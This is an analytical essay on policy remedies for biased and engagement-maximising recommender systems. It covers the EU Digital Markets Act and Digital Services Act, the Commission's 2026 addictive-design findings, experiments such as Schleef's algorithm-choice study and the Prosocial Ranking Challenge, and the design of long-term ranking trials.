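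Amazon's brands fell in the ranking after the company became a gatekeeper, even though it had not been fined. This is better evidence that the Act can change a platform's behaviour. Pires reports Joel Waldfogel's estimate that those brands had an average advantage of 24 positions over similar products from other sellers. However, Pires also cites Jürgensmeier and Skiera's argument that researchers should measure a product's total visibility across the platform, not just its position in search results. Amazon could move its brands down the search results but show them more often on its home page.

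### Motives that the ban leaves alone

Franck and Peitz map their classification of platforms' motives onto the Digital Markets Act and conclude that it protects certain choices and access rights but does not regulate the power to recommend as such. The main gaps are visible in the wording of Article 6(5).

| Motive | Does the ban on self-preferencing reach it? |
|---|---|
| **Selling the platform's own products** | Yes, if other companies offer similar ones |
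| **Drawing users into the platform's other services** | Yes, where the ranking favours those services |
| **Earning higher commissions from some outside sellers** | Not as self-preferencing, though ranking conditions must still be fair |
| **Keeping users engaged for longer** | No, unless it does so by favouring its own services |
| **Promoting political or social views** | No |

These gaps matter because a platform that can no longer act on one motive may act on another. In the earlier example, items A, B and C were worth 10, 8 and 5 to the user and earned the platform 1, 4 and 5. Suppose B is the platform's own product and the platform gives its margin twice the weight of the user's value. B scores 16, C scores 15 and A scores 12, so B comes first.

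Suppose a ban stops the platform from counting its margin on B. B's score falls to 8, and C ranks first because an outside seller pays a high commission on it. The platform no longer favours its own product, but the user gets 5 instead of 8. If the platform gave its margin and the user's value equal weight, the same ban would put A first and the user would gain 2. A regulator could use the requirement of fair conditions to stop the platform from promoting C, but it would have to decide how much a commission may count.

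Article 13 prohibits getting round the Act's other rules, and Franck and Peitz also consider ranking as a way of doing this. For example, a marketplace that is not allowed to stop sellers from charging less on other sites could rank those who do so lower in its results.

### Disclosing how the ranking works

Disclosure is meant to reduce what a platform gains from steering users, without removing its motives for doing so. If users know how much a platform steers them, those who mind can leave or pay less. Disclosure could even help a platform like the one in Drugov and Jeon's streaming model, which would gain if users believed its promise of honest recommendations. Independently verified disclosure might make that promise credible.

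The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions. *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act* (Budzinski and Karg, 2022) describes the Act's approach to these systems as cautious. A list of factors reveals little unless it includes their weights. In the example of items A, B and C, the platform could truthfully say that it considers "relevance and commission" no matter how much weight it gives its own margin, and therefore no matter which item it puts first.

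Even exact ranking weights would mean little to most users, who don't know the margin on each item. Disclosure is therefore more useful to auditors, journalists and suppliers, who have the time to test it. They would also need to know about later changes, since a platform can alter the weights overnight.

### Separating recommendation from production

A government could remove the reason for self-preferencing by splitting a company in two, so that one business makes shows or products and an independent one recommends them. The regulator would need to keep the two businesses independent and predict how producers would respond, but it would not have to measure bias in every ranking.

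Guy Aridor and Duarte Gonçalves model these responses in a chapter of Aridor (2022), *The Social Network Mixtape*. In their model, a monopoly platform starts producing its own goods and steers consumers towards them. This changes how much the platform and outside producers invest, and leaves consumers worse off than if the platform had stayed out of production. Even so, Aridor and Gonçalves find that separating the two businesses does not always help consumers.

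An invented example shows how investment could produce this result. Half of a service's 100 viewers suit its own shows and half suit an outside studio's. Watching the wrong kind of show costs a viewer 3. The service recommends its own shows to 70 people, including all those who suit them, and the large audience justifies spending enough to make the shows worth 10. The outside studio has only 30 viewers, so it spends less and its shows are worth 6. Total value to viewers is:

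(50 × 10) + (20 × 7) + (30 × 6) = 820

After separation, everyone gets the right kind of show and each producer has 50 viewers. If both producers make shows worth 9, total value rises to 900. If they make shows worth only 8, it falls to 800, although nobody gets a biased recommendation. A regulator who checked only whether viewers got the right kind of show would approve of the separation in both cases.

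After separation, the independent recommender also needs its own source of income. If it charges commissions or sells prominence, its former sister company can pay for the favorable ranking it used to get free.

### Making platforms interoperable

Interoperability would let people on one social network see and reply to posts from another, just as people with different email providers can write to each other. Risco and Lleonart-Anguix (2024) argue in *Feed for Good?* that this could give platforms a reason to choose better algorithms.

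People in their model enjoy reading posts, expressing their own views and agreeing with others. They also want accurate information for a decision, such as whether to get vaccinated. The probability that they keep scrolling after each post depends on how much they are enjoying themselves, not on how much they are learning. A platform that maximises engagement therefore shows them posts from people much like themselves. As the platform grows, it can fill each user's feed with posts from people almost identical to that user, who then learns almost nothing.

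Risco and Lleonart-Anguix find that a chronological feed is generally not a good enough alternative. They also test a feed that adds one person with opposite views to the top. This addition improves learning and slightly reduces engagement, but they acknowledge that real users might ignore someone they completely disagree with.

People join the network their friends use, which hinders competition. Suppose a user has 90 friends on a large network and 10 on a small one, and values being able to reach each friend at 1. The user values the large network's algorithm at 20 and the small one's at 50.

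| | Large network | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate networks** | 90 + 20 = 110 | 10 + 50 = 60 |
| **Interoperable networks** | 100 + 20 = 120 | 100 + 50 = 150 |

When networks are separate, a user chooses a large one over a small one with a better algorithm. Interoperability would let the user reach everyone from either network, so the networks would have to compete on their algorithms. Risco and Lleonart-Anguix argue that interoperability would be enough to make platforms adopt the algorithm that is best for users overall. A regulator would only need to check that each network passed on posts properly, without having to define that algorithm.

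No such requirement exists for social networks, though Article 7 of the Digital Markets Act covers messaging services such as WhatsApp. In July the European Commission (2026) adopted the closest recent measures, two sets of requirements specifying how Google must share search data and open its Android operating system to rival AI services. Google said on 29 September that it had appealed, citing privacy (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google appeals against EU order to share data*).

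The argument for interoperability assumes that people join the network whose algorithm offers them the most. In the model, people cannot control their scrolling, but they can judge algorithms well when choosing a network. If real users can't judge algorithms well, networks might compete on advertising or appearance instead.

### Testing whether people can choose an algorithm

Other proposals would let users choose a recommender without leaving the platform. In 1997 Paul Resnick and Hal Varian imagined recommender systems run by firms separate from the shops. Francis Fukuyama and colleagues revived the idea in 2020 under the name "middleware", independent software that sits between a platform and its users. The social network Bluesky already lets people subscribe to different feeds.

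Schleef's lottery experiment is directly relevant to these proposals because its subjects could pay for the algorithm they preferred. Schleef recruited American workers online in July 2024 and analyzed data from 284 of them. Each subject first stated the smallest sure payment they would accept instead of an even chance of $10 or nothing. Someone who says $5 is neutral about risk, someone who says less dislikes it, and someone who says more enjoys it.

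In each later round, one of the two algorithms ranked 20 lotteries with prizes of up to $10, and the subject chose from the top ten. The better algorithm considered only each lottery's value to the subject, while the platform's also subtracted its cost:

platform's score = value to the subject − expected payout

Schleef put both terms on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives an invented example for a cautious subject who would accept $2.50 instead of the even chance of $10.

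| | Value to the subject | Expected payout | Platform's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$5 for certain** | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| **Even chance of $5 or $10** | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The second lottery can never pay less than the first, so the algorithm that serves the subject ranks it higher. The platform's algorithm ranks the certain $5 higher because it is cheaper and the subject still values it fairly highly.

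Subjects completed ten rounds with each algorithm, in random order, knowing them only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2". They chose the top lottery 44.6 per cent of the time with the better algorithm and 21.3 per cent with the platform's. They therefore partly compensated for the worse ranking by looking further down the list, but they still chose lotteries with an expected payout $0.70 lower. Allowing for their attitudes to risk, the loss was worth $0.57 a round. People who were nearly neutral about risk lost the most, because they wanted high payouts, which were against the platform's interests.

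Schleef then gave each subject $1 and a slider that set the chance of getting each algorithm for ten more rounds. An even chance was free, and each percentage point in either direction cost 2 cents, so certainty cost the full dollar. On average, subjects spent 14 cents more on the better algorithm than on the worse one, equivalent to raising its chance from 50 to 57 per cent.

Subjects' payments had little to do with what they stood to gain. Gains from the better algorithm, attitude to risk, time saved and the order of the algorithms together explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in payment. Strongly risk-averse subjects paid about 1 cent on average. Strongly risk-seeking subjects paid the most, nearly 40 cents, although the better algorithm's top recommendations were worth less to them than to risk-neutral subjects. That figure is imprecise because the group was small. The better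 algorithm did not save time, since subjects spent about 18 seconds on each choice with both algorithms.

### What the experiment implies for user choice

Schleef concludes that offering consumers a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect them, but that platforms might be able to sell a better algorithm. These conclusions are in some tension, because if people will pay for an algorithm but what they pay doesn't depend on its quality, a company has more reason to make it seem better than to improve it.

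The prices in the experiment make this conclusion less secure. Spending the full dollar raised the chance of getting the better algorithm by 50 percentage points, so it made financial sense only if that algorithm was worth at least $2 more. By Schleef's calculation, the difference was always less than $2. It averaged $0.70, so spending the dollar brought an expected gain of $0.35.

A subject who understood everything and cared only about money would therefore have left the slider in the middle, however much they stood to gain, so even perfect judges would have shown no link between benefit and payment. Subjects did pay, spending 14 cents on an improvement worth about 5 cents, which is a stronger sign of poor judgement. Even that could have been sensible if the worse list was more tiring to use. A more informative test would charge 25 cents for certainty, so that only subjects who stood to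 gain more than 50 cents should pay.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond lotteries. Schleef argues that choosing between lotteries resembles choosing between products with different spreads of customer ratings, but is easier because only the probabilities vary, so people who struggle with lotteries should struggle more with real products. But Schleef's subjects could see the odds and find a good lottery under either algorithm, so they needed a good ranking less than a listener who cannot judge a song before hearing it. Schleef also cites an experiment by Jessica Fong, Olivia Natan and Ranmit Pantle in which people learned, without being told, that a ranking algorithm had changed.

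Subjects also had no ratings or expert advice about the algorithms. The experiment is therefore evidence against simply adding a menu of algorithms to a platform's settings, but it is weaker evidence about a menu that shows independent test results beside each option. A tester would need the platform's data and a way of measuring what users value to produce a label showing, for example, that one recommender costs its users 5 per cent more than another. Sellers might also respond to a better recommender by raising prices. According to Schleef, Aaron Kaye found in 2024 that personalised recommendations improved matches but let firms raise their prices, which cancelled the benefit to consumers.

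### Proving bias from a ranking

Most of these remedies are harder to enforce because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a ranking is biased. Franck and Peitz point out that users and suppliers often cannot see whether an item is prominent because it is relevant, because somebody paid, or because the platform gains in some other way. Investigators can't simply compare the ranking with an unfiltered list because, as Franck and Peitz note in their later paper, selecting and ordering items is part of the service users come for.

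A skewed ranking is weak evidence of a commercial motive because, as Fletcher and colleagues show, recommenders also favour certain products when the platform is trying to serve its users. Suppose, using invented figures, that an investigator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a shop steers customers towards its own brand, then finds that the brand ranks suspiciously high. If that would happen in 90 per cent of shops that steer and 60 per cent of those that don't, the investigator's estimate should rise only to 39 per cent.

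Internal records could be far more revealing, such as a memo in which managers choose a ranking because it earns more, though their own tests show it is worse for customers. If investigators would find such a memo in 40 per cent of shops that steer and 2 per cent of those that don't, finding one would by itself raise the estimated probability that a shop steers from 30 to about 90 per cent. But the company holds these records, and it may never have written its reasons down.

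The Digital Markets Act reduces this problem by requiring gatekeepers to demonstrate that they comply. The problem was also smaller in the Google decision because it largely concerned visible features, such as interactive boxes and tabs that rivals did not get. A small bonus for the platform's own products, hidden among hundreds of signals in a score, would be much harder to find. The resulting ranking would look the same as if those products had been fairly judged slightly better.

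## Remedies when the system has shaped its users

Even after a regulator makes a platform remove a hidden bonus for its own products, an honest ranking may produce the same result if the bonus has already changed what users want. In the earlier example of background music, a listener at first rated a session of their usual artists at 10 and the cheap background music at 6. After months of steering, the ratings were 8 and 9 respectively. If a regulator then equalised the royalties, the service would have no reason to prefer the background music, but a ranking based on the listener's current tastes would still put it first.

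### Why better incentives are not enough

More competition would not help this listener either. If they could choose between two services, they would pick the one that plays background music, because they now like that music more. Competition rewards the service that best satisfies people's current tastes, regardless of which service formed those tastes.

Asking the listener how satisfied they are gives a misleading answer, because the standard they judge by has moved.

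| Ratings used to score the change to background music | Effect per session |
|---|---|
| **The original ratings throughout** | −4 |
| **The ratings at the time of each survey** | −1 |
| **The later ratings throughout** | +1 |

A before-and-after survey produces the middle row. It compares the listener's original rating of their usual artists, 10, with their current rating of the background music, 9. The difference of −1 combines a loss of 4, because the listener originally liked the background music less, with a gain of 3, because they came to like it more. If the service had raised their liking for the background music by one more point, the survey would have shown no harm.

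Removing the algorithm may not restore users' earlier tastes. Switching off X's algorithm had no effect on political opinions, perhaps because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. A remedy for this kind of influence must therefore judge welfare by something other than users' current choices, or explain why those choices are a good enough standard.

### Letting users opt out

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess things like a person's interests. A 2026 proposal in Australia also relies on an opt-out.

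Opt-outs fit Sugden's opportunity criterion, since they add an option and take none away. But the criterion doesn't require that the option be good or that anyone use it.

A feed without profiling can still be commercially biased. For example, a video service could show everyone the same list, with the highest-commission videos first. The rule also doesn't address how earlier recommendations influence a feed of followed accounts.

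Users may also give up on the alternative too soon. Suppose that someone used to an algorithmic feed gets 7 a month from it. The feed without profiling seems dull at first, but they enjoy it more as their tastes readjust. (The figures are invented.)

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without profiling, this month** | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Without profiling, total so far** | 4 | 10 | 18 | 26 | 34 | 42 | 50 |
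| **Algorithmic feed, total so far** | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 35 | 42 | 49 |

The user is better off each month from the third onwards, but it takes until the seventh for their total welfare to overtake what the algorithmic feed would have given them. Someone who tries the option for a week will probably switch back. An opt-out that expires when the user closes the app would barely help this person, while one that lasts until they cancel it gives their tastes time to readjust. But the feed might stay dull, and the user cannot tell from a week's trial whether it will.

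A low opt-out rate is weak evidence that a feed serves its users well, because the people whose tastes it has changed most may be the least likely to opt out.

A platform could go further and let users reset the feed by erasing what the algorithm has inferred about them. This works well if the algorithm has inferred someone's tastes wrongly, but if it has changed their tastes, they will click on the same things as before and it will soon learn those tastes again. A reset would do more if the platform also listed the accounts the user had followed on the algorithm's suggestion and offered to unfollow them.

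### Limits on addictive design

Opt-outs leave users to protect themselves. The European Commission has begun to demand changes to the services instead, and in 2026 it published three sets of findings about addictive or harmful feeds.

| Date | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| **6 February** | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender |
| **10 July** | Meta | The same features on Facebook and Instagram |
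| **6 November** | TikTok | The "rabbit hole effect" of the "For You" feed |

All three are preliminary findings that the companies have breached the Digital Services Act, and they impose no fines. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) sets out the next steps. Meta can examine the evidence and reply, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it may issue a non-compliance decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok faces the same maximum and disputes the November findings.

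Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the legal basis is Articles 34 and 35 of the Act. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks. In the February findings, TikTok was accused of disregarding signs of compulsive use. These signs included how long minors spent on the app at night and how often users opened it, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026).

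The European Commission described the changes it wanted in both February and July. It considers that Meta, for example, should turn off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Meta already offers tools for managing time, but the Commission says users can easily dismiss them and that Meta's parental controls demand too much effort and technical skill.

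Whether the law supports such specific demands is disputed. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) points out that the Act does not define addictive design or mention infinite scroll or autoplay. Under European law, an authority can punish a company only for breaking a rule clear enough that the company could know in advance what it required. The Commission could have issued guidelines on this kind of risk under Article 35(3), as it did for the protection of minors under a different article, but it has not. However, Article 35 does refer to changing the design of a service and its recommender system, so the companies had some warning.

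In its case against X, the Commission took about seventeen months to go from preliminary findings to a final decision. At the same pace, it would decide on Meta in December 2027 and on TikTok's rabbit holes in April 2028, not counting any appeals. The companies could settle sooner by offering binding commitments, which Verfassungsblog suspects is the Commission's real aim.

#### A standard based on health

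The welfare criterion behind these findings is users' physical and mental health, rather than satisfaction of their old or new preferences. Its advantage is that a platform cannot change it by changing people's tastes. For example, someone who learns to enjoy scrolling until 3 a.m. still loses sleep. But the criterion is incomplete, because a feed could make people fond of whatever is cheapest to supply without harming their health.

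Turning off autoplay is a better remedy for conflicting preferences than for changed ones. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, it would make users less likely to continue to the next item on impulse, so sessions would end closer to when they wanted to stop. It would not directly change which videos the feed selects, and an algorithm that still maximises viewing time could respond by choosing videos that make people more eager to tap for the next one. The DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) similarly describes addictive design as a combination of interface features, user data and algorithms, rather than a list of separate features.

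The November findings concern how the feed selects content. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful if the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. In its press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission objects that the system interprets repeated watching and liking as "positive signs of interest". In effect, it is objecting to inferring what is good for people from what they do.

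A mild preference can turn a feed into a rabbit hole even if the user's tastes never change. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone watches 60 per cent of the sad videos they see and 40 per cent of the others, and that each day's feed copies the mix of what they watched the day before. If 10 per cent of the first day's videos are sad, the share rises to 14 per cent on the second day, 20 per cent on the third and 56 per cent on the seventh. If watching sad videos also makes the user more inclined to watch them, the share will rise faster.

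A rule limiting sad videos to a fifth of the feed would stop this on the third day. But it would also apply to a bereaved person who is looking for others in the same position and finds the videos comforting. The two users might click on exactly the same videos, so the platform would have to ask them what they want, preferably before sad videos had filled their feeds.

*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that Commission officials called the case the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommendation system. Regulators had already asked Meta in the July findings to make its recommender less engagement-oriented, so the TikTok case is more of a change in emphasis. Neither that request nor the objection to rabbit holes settles what should replace engagement. A platform could comply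 by ranking posts according to satisfaction surveys, which would bring back the problem of a standard that shifts as the system changes its users' preferences.

#### Court cases and evidence

American courts are dealing with addictive design through claims for damages. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury returned a verdict against Meta and YouTube. Unlike the Commission's findings, a verdict decides a case, though the losing side can appeal. The welfare test is also narrower. The court must decide whether a company's conduct left a particular person worse off than they would have been without it, so it does not have to define a good feed for everyone. It must still judge what that person would have been like without the service, which is especially hard if they have used it since childhood.

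Evidence about which limits work is still incomplete. *Addictive online design* (2026), a review by the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, covers what is known about how well different policy measures work, along with gaps and points of debate. It appeared in November, four months after the Commission told Meta what to change.

In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, participants used their phones less when they could set limits that they usually couldn't override immediately. This offers some support for limits that are hard to dismiss, and is consistent with the Commission's complaint about Meta's weaker tools. But the participants chose their own limits, and people may resent or evade a break that somebody else imposes.

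### Ranking for something other than engagement

A platform could instead keep its recommender and change what the recommender maximises. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the experiment by Stray and colleagues that altered people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, is the largest test of this idea. It compared five new rankings with a control group of 2,729 people whose feeds stayed as they were:

- **Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
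- **Bridging without toxicity** did the same and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- **Challenging stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a conservative praising a Democrat.
- **Diverse approval** replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.
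- **Added news** inserted reports from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics, matched to topics in the user's feed.

The table shows effects in standard deviations for polarisation and an index of people's experiences online, and in minutes for daily use. The index combines answers to questions such as whether people had learned something useful or seen something that affected them badly. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 per cent level.

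| | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook use | X use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bridging** | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| **Bridging without toxicity** | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| **Challenging stereotypes** | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| **Diverse approval** | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| **Added news** | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |
| **All five together** | −0.027* | −0.038* | See below | See below |

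The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, which the researchers measured by asking people how often they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their lives over the past two weeks. The average effect was −0.003 standard deviations, and an effect larger than about 0.04 in either direction is unlikely. Trust in other people rose slightly. Knowledge of the news did not improve, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

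Whether these rankings were good for users therefore depends on the criterion. They slightly reduced hostility, made people's experiences slightly worse and left their well-being much the same. Even the fall in polarisation is ambiguous, because people felt a little warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own, and both changes narrow the gap. The experiment did not measure whether participants welcomed either change.

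Stray and colleagues suggest that two of the rankings may have worsened people's experiences by replacing posts they valued with posts from accounts they didn't follow. This explanation doesn't fit the results very well, because the ranking that added news removed no posts, and the diverse approval ranking replaced political posts but had almost no effect on the index. Their other suggestions, that news is often depressing and that people dislike having their beliefs challenged, seem more likely.

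The effects on use matter because a platform will resist a ranking that drives people away. The researchers report that, across all five versions, use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, where participants averaged about 3 minutes a day. Their supplement gives almost the same figures for the two bridging versions alone, so the overall figures may be a mistake. A simple average of the five versions gives changes of −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. The main conclusion still holds because some rankings reduced hostility without reducing the use of every platform, but the increase on X is probably smaller than reported.

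Participants answered the last survey in January 2025, and the researchers began removing the extension in February. The experiment therefore shows what happens while a new ranking is running, but not whether any change in attitudes lasts after it ends.

#### When the algorithm learns from the remedy

The late-night experiment by Luo and colleagues shows what can happen after a remedy ends. The campaign, reported in a 2026 paper, ran for eight days in April and May 2022 on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. The platform boosted sleep reminders from 28 celebrities for a random tenth of its users until each had received one. This changed at most about one in 400 of the videos a typical user saw in a day.

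Late-night use had risen instead of falling, and was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week after the campaign, although the effect on total use had disappeared after the sixth. Over those eight weeks, the feeds also had a 3.9 per cent higher share of videos about games than the control group's feeds, and a 2.4 per cent lower share of videos about books.

The researchers' explanation, that the algorithm had discovered an existing interest in celebrities, leaves some puzzles. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6 per cent over the same period, much less than games. Only 18 per cent of the treatment group received a message, so the estimate implies that late-night use almost doubled that week among people who received one because of the campaign. That is a surprisingly large response to one video of under 30 seconds. Luo and colleagues point out that the categories that gained most had often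 appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's earlier feeds, which supports their explanation.

Whatever the mechanism, the campaign failed in its goal of getting people to sleep more. The researchers did not measure whether it made people worse off. Viewers may have found videos they enjoyed more, or they may have been more tired.

A remedy that changes the feed but leaves the old objective function in place may be unstable, because each change also produces data. If a platform inserts helpful videos into a feed, its algorithm may learn something from users' responses that works against the purpose of inserting them. The same could have happened in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The browser extension reordered posts after the platforms had chosen them, but the platforms presumably kept learning from what participants clicked.

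### Paternalism and defaults

Critics can reasonably call some of these remedies paternalistic, because a regulator or researcher decides what people should see or how they should spend their time. One reply is that every default shapes users, including the one a company has already chosen for its own reasons. For example, people watch more when autoplay is on than when it is off.

This reply answers the claim that leaving things alone respects users' choices, but it does not show which default is best. Suppose that, on reflection, 70 out of 100 users would want autoplay off and 30 would want it on, but only a tenth of people ever change a setting they dislike. Then 63 people are stuck with the wrong setting if autoplay is on by default, and 27 if it is off. If 70 users wanted autoplay on and 30 wanted it off, these results would be reversed.

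The size of each mistake matters as well as the number of people who suffer it. Someone who doesn't want autoplay may lose an hour's sleep, while someone who does want it has to tap the screen between videos. If the first mistake is five times as bad as the second, and both groups are equally unlikely to change the setting, autoplay should be off whenever more than one user in six would want it off:

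5 × share who want it off > 1 × share who want it on

The part of the Commission's request to Meta that would turn autoplay off by default is only mildly paternalistic, because people can turn it back on. A strict cap on sad videos would be more paternalistic. Meta has a commercial reason to keep prompting people to turn autoplay on again, so a rule that allowed endless prompts would not achieve much.

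The objection is stronger when a ranking aims to change users' attitudes. Somebody may feel cold towards a political party because they have thought carefully about its policies, and it is not obvious that a feed should make them feel warmer. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that such designs raise serious ethical and political questions, and say that they want to make conflict more constructive rather than eliminate it. Existing feeds also affect hostility, which is a good reason to study the alternatives but does not justify a platform in choosing its users' politics, even for a good cause.

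One way to reduce the paternalism is to let users choose the objective before the system has had much time to influence them, and to have them renew the choice occasionally. Milli and colleagues' ranking by stated preference could be used for this, although in their audit it showed users fewer posts from the other political side. A choice made at the start risks lock-in, but with a record of it, users could at least compare it with what they want now.

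### How to test a remedy when preferences change

A trial of a new ranking usually lasts a few weeks and compares engagement or satisfaction at the end. It would have to start earlier and end later to detect changes in preferences.

Before the trial, participants would rate a fixed set of items, including types of content they rarely see, with the names and predicted ratings hidden. They would also say how long they want to spend on the service and which changes in their tastes they would welcome or object to. Existing users' answers already reflect the current algorithm, so the trial should include as many new users as possible.

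The platform would then randomly assign people to the current ranking, the new one or a feed without profiling, for perhaps a year. Six months was long enough for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge to find small effects on attitudes, but tastes that develop through familiarity may take longer.

Everyone then uses the same feed for several months in a withdrawal phase. Differences between the groups could persist for at least three reasons: people's tastes may have changed, they may have kept the accounts they followed, or the algorithm may have kept what it learned about them. To tell these apart, the platform could randomly divide each group again.

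| | Keep the algorithm's record of the user | Restore the record from before the trial |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep new follows** | All three influences remain | Tastes and follows remain |
| **Remove new follows** | Tastes and the algorithm's record remain | Only tastes remain |

If a difference remains in the bottom right cell, it probably lies in the people themselves. The record would have to stay frozen during this phase, or the algorithm would soon learn the new tastes again. Participants would need to agree to this in advance and get their accounts back afterwards.

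Such a trial would have to be large. A simple comparison needs about 15.7/d² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. For an effect of 0.03, close to the fall in polarisation in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, that is roughly 17,400 people per group. Measuring the same outcome beforehand would cut this by 64 per cent, to about 6,300, if people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8.

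Many people would also drop out. Of the 9,386 participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, at most 40 per cent completed the last survey. Recruitment cost more than $400,000, but a platform could run a longer trial far more cheaply because it already has the users and does not need a browser extension. However, it would be a poor judge of its own results, so outside researchers should register the measures beforehand and analyse the data.

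The last step is to report the results side by side under several welfare criteria. Participants in every group would rate samples of both feeds without knowing which was which. Suppose the results were as follows, with invented ratings out of 10.

| Who rates the feeds | Current feed | New feed |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone, before the trial** | 4 | 8 |
| **The current feed's users, after a year** | 8 | 5 |
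| **The new feed's users, after a year** | 3 | 8 |
| **The current feed's users, three months after leaving it** | 6 | 7 |

In an ordinary satisfaction survey, each group would rate only its own feed, and the feeds would tie at 8. The full table shows that people favour the current feed only while they are using it. This counts against the current feed, but not decisively, because some worthwhile tastes also fade without practice. For example, a pianist who stops playing for three months may enjoy difficult music less.

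The researchers should therefore report other measures besides these ratings, including sleep, well-being, time spent beyond what users had planned, and whether users approve of how their tastes have changed. If the new feed does better on all of them, nobody has to decide which criterion is correct. If it does better on some and worse on others, the platform or regulator has to say which measure it is relying on, and should have named that measure before seeing the results.
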